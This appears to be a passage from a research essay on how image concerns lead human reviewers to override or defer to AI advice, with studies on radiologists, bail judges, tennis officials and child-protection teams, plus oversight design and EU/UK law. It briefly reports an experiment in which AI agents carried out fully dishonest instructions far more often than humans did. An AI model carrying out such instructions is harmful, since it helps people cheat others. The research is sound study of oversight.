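The same record can have the opposite effect if it goes to her superior. In Almog's model, a reviewer whose reliance is visible keeps her own answer unless the AI's lead over her is larger than the reliance penalty, π. The freelancers who scored each other in his experiment applied a penalty of about 36 percentage points. If a superior applied the same penalty, overriding would be worthwhile for both the good and the poor reviewers in the example, since the AI leads them by 5 and 30 points respectively.

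| Who sees the record | Disagreements overridden | Accuracy on disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 67% | 50% |
| The reviewer alone | 50% | 55% |
| Her superior alone | 100% | 40% |

If both of them see it, every disagreement still ends in an override, because the penalty is enough on its own.

A superior who read the whole record carefully could judge a reviewer by her first answers and ignore how often she deferred to the AI. The penalty for deferring and the difference between the two readers would then disappear. Almog's evaluators give some reason to doubt this, because they knew how accurate each worker had been and still rated workers lower for relying on the AI.

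Almog's experiments support the half of the prediction that concerns superiors. No study found so far has tested the other half on reviewers. The nearest is *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), in which people practised fractions with an AI assistant that gave full solutions only on request. The experiment had 704 participants, including a group without AI. Between exercises, some of those using the assistant saw a summary of how much help they had asked for, a note on what this meant for their skills, and a prompt to think about their understanding. This cut the odds of asking for a full solution by about half and improved results in a later test without AI. Offering more points for using less help had no detectable effect on either.

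So a private record can change how people use an AI, even where a reward does not. But these learners came to rely on the AI less, whereas the prediction is that reviewers will rely on it more. The difference comes from the content of the record. The learners read that relying on the AI was bad for their skills. A reviewer who got a monthly count of how often she had deferred to the AI, without any results, might well respond by overriding it more. The prediction applies only to a record of how good her own answers were.

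An honestly overconfident reviewer would also learn from seeing their record, so a fall in overrides would not by itself show that self-image had been the cause. Timing would help separate the two explanations. If a hospital announced in January that radiologists would see their records in March, honest overconfidence should last until they had read them. A radiologist who overrides so that she can think well of herself later should start doing so less in January, because she already knows that her overrides will no longer decide what she thinks of herself. Drobner's participants likewise treated bad news differently as soon as they knew they would learn the truth, so an early fall could also come from self-serving beliefs and would not distinguish them from self-signalling.

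More honesty might also have a downside. In the 2002 model, confidence is useful because it motivates people to make an effort when effort is worthwhile. Checking an AI's answer takes effort, and a radiologist who sees from her record that the software was right in 65 of her last 100 disagreements with it may conclude that there is little point in examining the scan herself.

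## When image concerns make reviewers defer to the AI

A radiologist who thinks a brain scan is clear may still report a bleed because the AI has flagged one. If she dismisses the flag and the patient dies, everyone will ask why she ignored the software, whereas a false alarm leads to an unnecessary second scan that hardly anyone hears about. Concern for her image then leads her to accept an answer she thinks is probably wrong, rather than to override one that is probably right.

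### Blame for being wrong against advice

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, modelled this kind of deference. A judge must release or jail a defendant. Jailing someone harmless does harm c₁, and releasing someone who then offends does harm c₂. A judge who cares only about these harms releases a defendant if the chance of an offence is no higher than

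c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

If the algorithm has recommended jail, she also expects a personal loss, Δ, if she releases the defendant and he offends. She then releases him only if the chance is no higher than

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ)

Suppose c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 4, so she would release anyone with a risk of 20% or less. If Δ is 5, the limit falls to 10%, and she jails people with a risk of 10% to 20% even though she believes she should release them. Her estimate of the risk already takes the algorithm's advice into account, so what she has learned from it doesn't explain why she jails them.

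The extra loss could be an audit, a lawsuit or a hostile newspaper story. McLaughlin and Spiess also derive this loss from prospect theory, in which people compare outcomes with a reference point and feel losses more strongly than equal gains. If the recommended action becomes the reference point, a mistake made by departing from it hurts more, even if nobody else knows what the algorithm recommended. This is close to a self-image motive, but the reviewer can feel the loss without necessarily concluding anything about her ability.

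Reviewers usually stand to lose more by overriding cautious advice than by being more cautious than the AI. A doctor who orders a needless test against the AI's advice is unlikely to face a lawsuit. A judge who jails a harmless defendant against the AI's advice is safe too, because no one will see how the defendant would have behaved if released.

Deference wastes what the reviewer knows. In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, the judge and the algorithm each see half of the evidence, and both halves matter equally. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, a judge working alone is right 75% of the time, and one who weighs the algorithm's recommendation properly is right 87.5% of the time. That falls to about 81% if she never dares to overrule "jail", and back to 75% if she never dares to overrule either recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation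 leaves decisions worse than no recommendation. Withholding the algorithm's advice in borderline cases can help, because the judge then has no recommendation to overrule.

### Judges who can point to a recommendation

If reviewers get extra blame for mistakes they make by overriding advice, they may get less blame for mistakes they make by following it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) tested this using a change in Kentucky's bail system. Court officers there could already tell judges whether a scoring tool rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail. A judge could override it by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

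Albright set out two opposing predictions. If a recommendation only conveys information, judges who already knew the risk rating should have kept deciding as before. If it also reduces the blame for a mistake, they should have become more lenient, but only towards defendants covered by the recommendation.

In about 131,000 cases, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who received lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants. The law had also made discussing the ratings compulsory, which could explain some of the rise. Albright estimated that judges had already used them in about 80% of cases. After allowing for that, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases just below the high-risk cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people with minor charges and no risk factors,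 whose low risk was obvious without a rating.

The recommendation clearly did more than inform judges, but the evidence that it worked by reducing blame is indirect. Albright offers anecdotes, such as New York judges who said in court that the law had forced them to release people. Kentucky's judges may instead have followed the recommendation because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes. In another version of the abstract, Albright says more cautiously that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions". A state law also protects a judge from blame better than a software company's advice would.

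Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used risk scores strategically to manage competing pressures. An election is one such pressure. Angelova and colleagues studied 38,953 bail hearings before 55 judges, 17 of whom faced re-election in 2017. Just before the vote, those 17 became much more likely to follow advice to detain, and their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so deferring more did not make the judges' use of the algorithm noticeably more effective.

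Voters may hear about a crime committed by someone a judge released, and she looks worse if she had ignored a warning. However, a judge who simply became tougher before an election would also follow more advice to detain. The Kentucky result is better evidence that recommendations themselves affect decisions, because the risk ratings stayed the same when the recommendations were introduced.

### How jurors judge a doctor who disagreed

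Experiments with mock jurors measure blame directly. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who was sued after missing an abnormality. In the brain bleed case, 56% sided against the radiologist when no AI was used, and nearly three quarters did when an AI had found the bleed.

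When the AI had missed the bleed too, 50% of jurors sided against the radiologist. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that the difference between this and 56% could easily be due to chance. So the experiment is good evidence that disagreeing with a correct AI adds blame, but little evidence that agreeing with a mistaken one removes it. The share siding against the radiologist fell to a third when jurors also learned how often the AI's all-clears were wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume AI gets everything right and become more sympathetic to radiologists when they learn that it doesn't.

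Jurors also care how the radiologist reached her answer. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up with 282 people, in which a radiologist again dismissed an AI's correct warning of a bleed. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that nearly 75% sided against her if she had read the scan once, with the AI's answer in view, compared with 53% if she had read it first without the AI and then with it. Her final answer and the harm to the patient were the same in both cases, but reading the scan twice may have made her seem more careful.

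Another experiment tested whether following an AI protects doctors from blame, separately from the quality of the treatment. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) told participants about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor gave either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one. An AI had recommended one of the doses, and the doctor either followed or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

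| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US laypeople | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German laypeople | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

Americans rated the same harmful treatment about 0.4 points more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, whether the dose was standard or nonstandard. For German physicians the difference was clear only for the nonstandard dose, and for German laypeople only for the standard one. The American results repeat a pattern from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), a study of 2,000 US adults.

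In the study by Yang, Dai and colleagues described earlier, clinicians rated physicians who used AI as less skilled. A doctor who follows an AI may therefore seem less able to her colleagues but less blameworthy to a jury. The two groups judge different things, and only the jury starts out knowing that a patient was harmed.

Records from practice show that reviewers agree with AI more over time, but not why. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have feared blame for dismissing a flag, learned that the software was usually right, or stopped checking it as closely.

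### Leaving the questionable part to the AI

Suppose a reviewer at an insurance company earns a bonus for keeping payouts low. The AI recommends refusing a claim that she thinks is valid. If she approves the refusal, she can get her bonus and still tell herself that the software made the decision. Deferring protects her view of her own character, as staying ignorant did for people in the "moral wiggle room" experiments.

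Her choice depends on how much less approving the AI's refusal would reveal about her than writing the refusal herself. Suppose the bonus is worth 0.2 to her, and she would lose 0.4 if she went from being certain that she is fair to being certain that she isn't. If writing the refusal herself would make her 80 percentage points less sure that she is fair, she would lose 0.32, which is more than the bonus is worth to her, so she would pay the claim. If approving the AI's refusal would make her only 30 points less sure, she would lose 0.12, which is less than the bonus is worth, so she would approve it.

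People do use human intermediaries in this way. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three experiments in which some people repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient, while others hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when an agent decided, and in many cases almost nothing. The people who hired agents could get a selfish result without choosing the amount themselves.

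Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues extended this to machines in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants instructed an AI to do tasks in which cheating paid. The preprint, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that participants asked for more cheating when they could choose the machine's training data or give it a broad goal instead of spelling the cheating out. This happened whether or not they had chosen to delegate.

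Köbis and colleagues found that participants who wrote instructions in ordinary language did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to, so vagueness seems to matter more to the person giving the instructions than whether the agent is a machine. But the machines were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

These participants gave instructions in advance, whereas a reviewer sees a specific recommendation and has to approve it. That leaves her less room to be vague about what she is agreeing to. The experiments also don't show whether people wanted to protect their self-image or avoid blame from others.

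### Umpires who can be corrected in public

In professional tennis, officials call a ball in or out without help. Since 2006, players at many tournaments have been able to challenge a call, and a screen shows where the Hawk-Eye camera system estimates the ball landed. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared 109 men's matches played before challenges were introduced with 589 played afterwards. Hawk-Eye had recorded the ball in all of these matches.

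Officials mainly exchanged mistaken "out" calls for mistaken "in" calls. For balls that landed up to 20 mm out, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%, while for balls up to 20 mm in, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. Within 100 mm of the line, the overall error rate fell by 1.1 points, which could be chance.

When Hawk-Eye reverses an "in" call during a rally, the point is over. A mistaken "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Officials avoided this second argument by calling more close balls in. Yet review corrected 34% of mistaken "in" calls and only 22% of mistaken "out" calls. An official who just wanted to be corrected less often would have called more close balls out, so officials seem to have cared more about how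 unpleasant a correction would be than how likely it was.

After Hawk-Eye reversed a call during a match, officials also leaned towards the opposite call on later close balls, and the shift was larger when the mistaken call had been "out". Almog and colleagues cannot tell whether the cause was embarrassment, a wish to avoid contentious rulings, or learning. The tournaments with challenges also differed in other ways from those without. Comparing only events that appeared in both groups reduces the gap between the changes in the two kinds of mistake from 14.5 to 10.2 points, and the smaller estimate could be due to chance.

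The officials didn't know Hawk-Eye's verdict when they made their calls, so they weren't deferring to it. But a radiologist could react in the same way if an AI checks her readings afterwards. If missing a tumour is more embarrassing than reporting a harmless shadow, she may report more shadows, and so agree more often with an AI that flags many of them.

### Which way the pressure runs

Image concerns can make reviewers override the AI or defer to it, depending on which trait they want to show and which act people take as evidence of it. The effect also depends on which mistakes observers notice more easily, those made by overriding the AI or those made by agreeing with it. Wanting to seem independent can make reviewers override more. But a radiologist who wants to seem careful will accept more of the AI's warnings if a missed tumour leads to an inquiry and a needless scan doesn't.

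A single condition can combine both pressures. Let p be the chance that the reviewer's answer is right and κ the chance that the AI's is. As before, π is the reliance penalty. D is the extra blame for a wrong override and E the extra blame for a wrong acceptance, both in the same units as π. She accepts the AI's answer if

κ − π − E(1 − κ) > p − D(1 − p)

The table shows her choice in two disagreements when E is zero. It sets π at 0.36, the penalty Almog found when freelancers rated each other, and uses an invented figure for D.

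| Penalties | Her answer 60% likely to be right, the AI's 35% | Her answer 35% likely to be right, the AI's 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None | Override | Accept |
| Reliance penalty only (π = 0.36) | Override | Override, losing 25 points of accuracy |
| Blame for wrong overrides only (D = 1) | Accept, losing 25 points of accuracy | Accept |
| Both | Override | Accept |

With both penalties, she makes the right choice in each case because the two pressures happen to offset each other. If a hospital removed only one penalty, one of her two decisions would get worse. So an override rate can look healthy even when reviewers have two strong image concerns.

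### Can a theory that allows both directions be wrong?

A defender of the theory can say that watched reviewers who override more want to seem independent, and that those who override less fear blame. Used this way, the theory doesn't predict whether being watched will make reviewers override more or less. This objection applies to the election and tennis findings, where image is one of several explanations that fit. It applies less to Albright's study, because the two theories in it predicted different results and the data could have contradicted either.

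The theory is testable only if researchers measure the penalties before they look at any overrides. They could show a hospital's senior doctors pairs of equally accurate radiologists, one of whom agrees with the AI more often, and ask them to rate each one. The doctors could also rate individual mistakes, to establish whether a wrong override looks worse than a wrong acceptance. The radiologists would have to guess these ratings, because they act on the penalties they expect. They would also estimate p and κ, the remaining terms in the condition above, for each scan.

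If radiologists at a hospital expected no penalty for relying on the AI and heavy blame for wrong overrides, the theory predicts that making their choices visible should not increase overriding. If it did, social image would be the wrong explanation in that hospital. Visibility should also reduce overriding in a department that admires reliance on AI and increase it in one that looks down on it, provided blame for mistakes is the same in both.

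To test for self-image, researchers would start by asking each reviewer whether she most wants to be independent or careful, how sure she is that she has that trait, and what she would conclude about herself from accepting the AI's advice once. They would use these questions because varying whether others can see her decisions can't test for self-image. If she is very sure she has the trait, her answer to the last question could determine whether she always overrides the AI or never does.

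Researchers could then promise some reviewers the private note proposed earlier, which would remind them how likely they had thought each answer was to be right. Reviewers who override to feel independent should override less. Those who accept the AI's warnings to feel careful should accept fewer that they think are wrong, because the note would remind them of their doubts about the AI. If the note made both groups override more, or both override less, or had no effect on either in a study large enough to detect one, self-signalling would not explain their choices.

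## What the predictions mean for the design of oversight

A safety reviewer is useful when she overrides the AI in cases where it is wrong. Suppose an AI gives a dangerous answer in 10 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer who wants to look independent rejects 40 answers that she would otherwise have accepted. If she picks them at random, she will on average stop 0.4 dangerous answers and reject 39.6 sound ones. The extra overrides in Almog's Upwork experiment lowered accuracy about as much as random rejections would have. A safety team that counted overrides might have concluded that those workers were checking the AI more closely, although they had become no better at spotting its mistakes.

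Almog's result concerns social image. Someone who overrides AI advice to protect her self-image might do less harm, because she could limit those overrides to close calls, but no study found so far has measured which decisions people override for this reason.

### Nine design choices

The predictions in the table below depend on reviewers wanting to be, or to look like, good independent judges. Several would reverse for people who care more about seeming careful or up to date. "Tested" means that an experiment on people reviewing an AI's answers varied the design choice and measured the result. "Partly tested" means that the evidence comes from a different group, covers only some reviewers, or comes from a study that changed other things along with the design choice. "Inferred" means that the prediction is based on the models or on indirect evidence.

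| Design choice | Effect if reviewers protect self-image | Effect if they protect social image | Main side effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide reliance records from superiors | None | Fewer overrides | People who accept everything are harder to find | Tested |
| Set a minimum override rate | More overrides, which say little about the reviewer | More overrides | Reviewers reject sound answers to fill the quota | Inferred |
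| Ask for the reviewer's answer before showing the AI's | More overrides, because accepting means backing down | More overrides if superiors see each switch, but less blame for errors | Each case takes longer | Partly tested |
| Require written reasons for overrides only | Fewer overrides, if the note records her doubts | Fewer overrides, including good ones | Reviewers accept answers they think are wrong | Inferred |
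| Give private feedback on the reviewer's own answers | Fewer costly overrides | None | She may stop checking closely | Partly tested |
| Insert test cases with known answers | Fewer costly overrides, if she sees her results | Depends on which mistakes the test counts | Reviewers may work harder only on suspected tests | Inferred |
| Show advice on only some cases | Fewer overrides among people who feel expert | Fewer occasions to look dependent | No help on the remaining cases | Partly tested |
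| Train staff and have managers endorse the tool | Fewer overrides, if agreeing stops looking weak | Fewer overrides | Too much acceptance | Partly tested |
| Give each whole case to a person or to the AI | None, as there is no advice to reject | None, for the same reason | Nobody checks the AI's share | Inferred |

### Who sees the records

Hiding people's reliance on AI from their superiors has the best support. In both of Almog's experiments, people whose use of the AI was visible were less accurate. On Upwork, the accuracy gap stayed about the same over all fifty rounds, so workers didn't get used to being watched during the half-hour job. Almog cites a related finding by Houeix that people in Senegal's taxi industry were slower to adopt digital payments because the payments left data others could observe, though they were worried about contract enforcement rather than their image.

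A hospital can show evaluators how accurate each radiologist is without showing who deferred to the AI. The hiring specialist in Almog's experiment saw workers' final accuracy in every group, and workers did best when the specialist saw nothing else. A dashboard that compares each radiologist's reliance on the AI with the department's average would repeat the comparison that Almog's Prolific participants expected to hear on a video call, and expecting it made them follow the AI less. Reassuring the evaluator about everyone's quality made no difference on Upwork, so it is not a substitute for hiding reliance.

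Override targets are likely to be worse than dashboards. Suppose an AI chooses between two options and is right in 95 of 100 cases. A careful reviewer overrides it four times and is right in three of them, which raises accuracy to 97%. Her manager then sets a minimum override rate of 10%, and she fills the quota by rejecting six more answers at random. Accuracy falls to about 91%, four points below the AI alone. With a maximum rate, a reviewer who has reached the limit must let the next error through.

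A reviewer who overrides to meet a quota also learns little about herself from doing so, like the man whose employer orders him to the food bank. The quota would therefore weaken the self-image motive but still produce the harmful overrides.

### What visibility costs and what it gains

Managers have good reason to want these records, which could expose any reviewers who approve everything without looking. On Upwork, visibility lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, which means 27 more errors per 1,000 cases. Whether exposing careless reviewers justifies the extra errors depends on how many of these reviewers there are and how serious the errors they let through are.

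Suppose the AI makes ten dangerous errors in every 1,000 cases. Attentive reviewers catch six of them, and reviewers who accept everything catch none. A department makes reliance visible, identifies everyone who accepts everything and gets them to work as attentively as their colleagues. It gains six dangerous errors caught per 1,000 cases, multiplied by the share of reviewers who had been accepting everything. Visibility is worthwhile if

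harm of one dangerous error ÷ harm of one ordinary error > 27 / (6 × share who accepted everything)

| Share who accepted everything | Extra dangerous errors caught per 1,000 cases | Extra ordinary errors per 1,000 cases | Visibility breaks even if one dangerous error is as bad as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 27 | 45 ordinary errors |
| 30% | 1.8 | 27 | 15 ordinary errors |
| 50% | 3.0 | 27 | 9 ordinary errors |

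A missed cancer may well be worse than 45 unnecessary second scans, so visibility could be justified in a hospital even if few radiologists are careless. Visibility would be much harder to justify for labelling photographs of bears and bicycles, where no mistake is much worse than another.

The calculation understates the errors that visibility adds if some reviewers had been accepting all the AI's advice. In Almog's task, a worker who did that would have been right 85% of the time, while workers whose reliance was visible were right 76.4% of the time. For such a reviewer, a fall from 85% to 76.4% would mean 86 extra errors per 1,000 cases, instead of the 27 used in the calculation. If one reviewer in ten had been accepting everything, the total would be about 33 extra errors per 1,000 cases, and the break-even point would rise from 45 to 55. The figure of 27 also comes from a task with blurred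 photographs and an AI with a known error rate, so a hospital would need its own estimate. It could get one by first making reliance visible in some randomly chosen teams.

### Test cases and private feedback

A department could find careless reviewers, without publishing how often each one follows the AI, by occasionally inserting an old case with a known answer and a wrong AI recommendation. If attentive reviewers catch six in ten of these errors, an attentive reviewer would miss five in a row only about 1% of the time, while someone who accepts every recommendation would miss all five.

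If a test contained only AI errors, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score, and reviewers who knew this would have a new reason to override. The department should therefore also include cases in which the AI is right but its answer looks doubtful, and count wrong overrides as well as wrong acceptances. It should tell staff that tests take place and keep test results out of real patients' files. These recommendations are inferred.

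Test cases can also supply feedback where real work provides none. A judge, for example, could practise on past defendants whom other judges released. These defendants would be less dangerous on average than the ones in her real cases, so her results would be an imperfect guide. Learning would also be slow. The reviewer in the earlier worked example needed about a hundred results, which would take ten months at ten test cases a month.

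For the reasons given in the earlier discussion of records, the feedback should go only to the reviewer and cover the accuracy of her first answers. This advice has been only partly tested, because the nearest experiment involved people learning fractions.

### When to ask for the reviewer's answer, and when for reasons

A reviewer can get feedback on her first answers only if she records them before she sees the AI's advice. Almog asked workers for first answers because they show exactly how often a recommendation changes someone's mind, and because workers then know that the researcher can track each change. When the advice appears first, an observer might need days or months to work out who relies on it most. A record that is useful to the reviewer can therefore also show her superior exactly how many times she changed her answer to follow the AI.

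Asking a reviewer for her answer before showing her the AI's also makes a change of mind harder for her to forget. A radiologist who types "no fracture" and then accepts the AI's "fracture" will remember giving way more clearly than one who saw the scan and the AI's answer together. The self-signalling model therefore predicts more protective overrides, unless she later sees how good her first answers were. However, mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had first read the scan alone. It seems sensible to record first answers and show them to the reviewer with the results, without telling her superiors how often she switched. Experiments have tested only parts of this combination.

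Almog asked everyone for a first answer, so his experiments can't show whether it matters if people answer before or after seeing the AI's answer. Researchers could test this by showing half the participants the AI's answer from the start, and making reliance on the AI visible for half of each group. If people mainly fear being seen to back down, visibility should do less harm when they see the AI's answer first.

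Many systems require a written reason only when a reviewer departs from the AI's advice. This makes overriding more work than accepting, and creates a document that a lawyer can quote if the override goes wrong. The requirement should reduce both harmful and useful overrides. Kentucky's bail law introduced such a requirement together with the recommendation, so Albright's results can't separate their effects.

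Asking a reviewer to explain her decision can help or hinder self-deception. If the form asks how likely she thinks her answer is to be right, it preserves her doubts, and the self-signalling model predicts fewer overrides for show. If it asks only for a justification, she may write one that convinces her. A fairer form would ask for both a probability and a short reason in a random sample of cases, whether or not she accepted the AI's answer. This is also an inference.

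### Giving advice on only some cases

An AI that withholds advice on some cases gives a reviewer fewer occasions to defer to it or refuse its advice. In the experiment on financial decisions described earlier, when the AI withheld advice at random, people who rated themselves as experts became more willing to accept its later advice. A real system would presumably withhold advice where it would help least. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* cites work by Wolczynski and colleagues showing that software can choose when to withhold advice according to each person's strengths.

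The paper also describes how constant advice can lead people to stop using it. In a study by Lebovitz and colleagues, radiologists in two of three departments found the AI's input so hard to reconcile with their own views that they stopped using it in their final judgements. Research on clinical warning systems has likewise found that doctors accept fewer alerts when they receive large numbers of them. Withholding advice also has a drawback, because studies of AI systems that refuse requests for safety reasons have found that users are often frustrated.

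To apply the result of the financial experiment, a hospital would have to decide which radiologists get less advice. The experiment suggests choosing them by how expert they feel, not by how accurate they are. But if radiologists had to rate their own expertise in front of colleagues, few would want to say they needed more help. A private setting that each radiologist could change would avoid this problem. The benefit of selective advice has been partly tested, but the benefit of a private setting is an inference.

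### Endorsement and training in child protection

The most encouraging evidence comes from a randomised trial reported in *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), in which child protection workers in a large Colorado county neither followed the algorithm closely nor ignored it. Each weekday morning, teams of about five, including a supervisor, discussed reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decided which families to investigate, choosing about 30%.

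For a randomly chosen group of families, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20. The score predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years, based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection. The screen showed no score for the other families. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months.

Managers encouraged the teams to consult the score but didn't require it, and nobody faced consequences for ignoring it. The teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. Their training included examples of when not to go by the score alone. A child with no history gets a low score, but state law requires an investigation if the new report clearly alleges sexual abuse. A high score can also reflect a child's long history when the new report describes nothing that counts as abuse.

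Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score. A wider index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Teams with the score chose better which families to investigate, without investigating more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Among children they decided not to investigate, later harm was lower than in the group without scores. When they did investigate, they found injuries in about 11% of children, compared with 6% in the group without scores.

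When the score was available, teams more often mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family in their notes. The score did not capture these details well. Almost all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where workers expressed uncertainty in their notes. Grimon and Mills think the score helped because it saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them more attention for the new allegation.

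The trial does not show that endorsement or training reduced image concerns. Workers discussed families from both groups after the same training and under the same managers, so the comparison measures only the effect of the score. Grimon and Mills didn't measure how workers thought they would look if they followed the score.

Several features of the setting would nevertheless weaken image concerns. The score was a number, not an instruction, so a team that chose not to investigate a high-scoring child hadn't formally overridden anything. The team had to agree unanimously, so it was hard to attribute a decision to one person's lack of judgement. Everybody also knew that the score did not take the new allegation into account. A worker who departed from the score could cite the allegation instead of claiming to be a better judge than the algorithm, and one who followed the score had still assessed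 the allegation, which the algorithm couldn't do.

Radiologists have less of this protection when the AI reads the same image they do. The Colorado result therefore supports the whole arrangement in a setting where people have information the AI lacks, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a manager's encouragement alone. A county could test that effect by having randomly chosen supervisors open each meeting with a reminder of what the score leaves out.

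If managers praise workers for using an AI, the workers may accept its advice even when they have good reason to think it is wrong. Managers would do better to praise workers for right decisions, whether they accept the advice or have good reason to override it.

### Dividing the cases instead of sharing them

Some image problems would disappear if the AI decided certain cases alone and people decided the rest without its advice. Almog's task contains pictures suited to this division, including some so blurred that the best policy is to accept the AI's answer without question. Almog also cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people working with AI are especially likely to fall short on decision tasks and on tasks where the AI already outperforms people.

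It is hard to tell beforehand which cases need a human reviewer, because the software can't always detect its own errors. Dividing the work between people and the AI also removes the human check from the cases in which everyone trusts the AI, so an unexpected failure there could go unnoticed for a long time. A department could reduce this risk by sending a random sample of the AI's cases to people who don't see its answers.

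The Colorado trial suggests that dividing cases between people and software is risky when people have information the software lacks. Legal and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have done and concluded that teams with the score probably did better. They also estimated that requiring an investigation above a certain score would probably not have helped.

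Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a softer version of such a rule. Reports with the highest risk scores lead to an investigation by default, but the score does not dictate the decision (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2022, *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services*). Under this default, someone must answer for the decision to leave a family alone. A worker who fears blame more than looking dependent on the score will investigate even when she thinks it is unnecessary.

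### What the law assumes

The EU's AI Act mainly guards against people accepting AI advice too readily. *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to override them and stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article does not mention the opposite tendency to reject good advice. It also requires that overseers be able to understand what the system is good and bad at, which should help someone who underrates it. But the workers in Almog's study knew how accurate their AI was, and still rejected its advice more often when a specialist could see what they did.

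The power to override is essential, and the evidence on image gives no reason to weaken it. An organisation can protect that power without treating its use as an achievement. The bigger gap is in how the law assigns responsibility. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers, the companies that supply AI systems, does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. The same criticism applies to image concerns, because the hospital or court usually decides who sees the logs, not the software company.

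Article 14 does not apply yet. It will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the amending regulation sets a date of 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Organisations therefore have time to try different oversight arrangements.

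Under Part 5 (*Data protection and privacy*) of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision with "no meaningful human involvement" counts as solely automated. Extra safeguards apply if it seriously affects someone. This raises the question of how to prove that a human review was real. A regulator who took overrides as proof of involvement would reward people for overriding, whether or not the AI was wrong.

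The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has taken a more limited position. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) quotes its early view that organisations should flag reviewers who both routinely agree with an AI's outputs and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" them. The ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the AI.

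In practice, a compliance officer can count how often a reviewer agrees with an AI far more easily than she can measure whether the reviewer really assessed its advice. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, and a careful reviewer catches three in five of its errors and never rejects a right answer. The reviewer agrees with the AI in 97% of cases, and has about a one in five chance of agreeing 50 times in a row. If 50 straight agreements trigger an inquiry, the reviewer's easiest way to avoid one is to reject something now and then. This incentive is inferred from the guidance rather than documented.

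The ICO's more recent work focuses on whether people properly review the system's results. *Meaningful human involvement* treats as critical whether someone can exercise real influence over the decision or simply applies the system's result without considering whether it is appropriate. The ICO found that employers often failed this test when they used software to score job applicants. In one of its examples, a manager studies the candidates marked green but only glances at those marked red before rejecting them, and the ICO counts those rejections as solely automated.

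ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) contains updated draft guidance from 31 March, which the regulator opened for consultation. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), published with the draft, mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. In comments on ICO guidance, the campaign group EPIC warned that an organisation could escape the rules by having a person press a button while the software makes the real decision.

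Evidence that a reviewer examined a case is hard to collect. Time on screen is a poor measure, because Upwork workers who were watched spent longer on their first answers but were no more accurate. Results on balanced test cases and first answers recorded before the advice appeared would be better evidence. A reviewer could also note what she considered that the AI did not. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that, in guidance from July 2025, the Dutch regulator asks human assessors to weigh all relevant factors, including those outside the algorithm's inputs. This resembles the training in Colorado, and a reviewer can do it whether or not she ends up agreeing with the AI.

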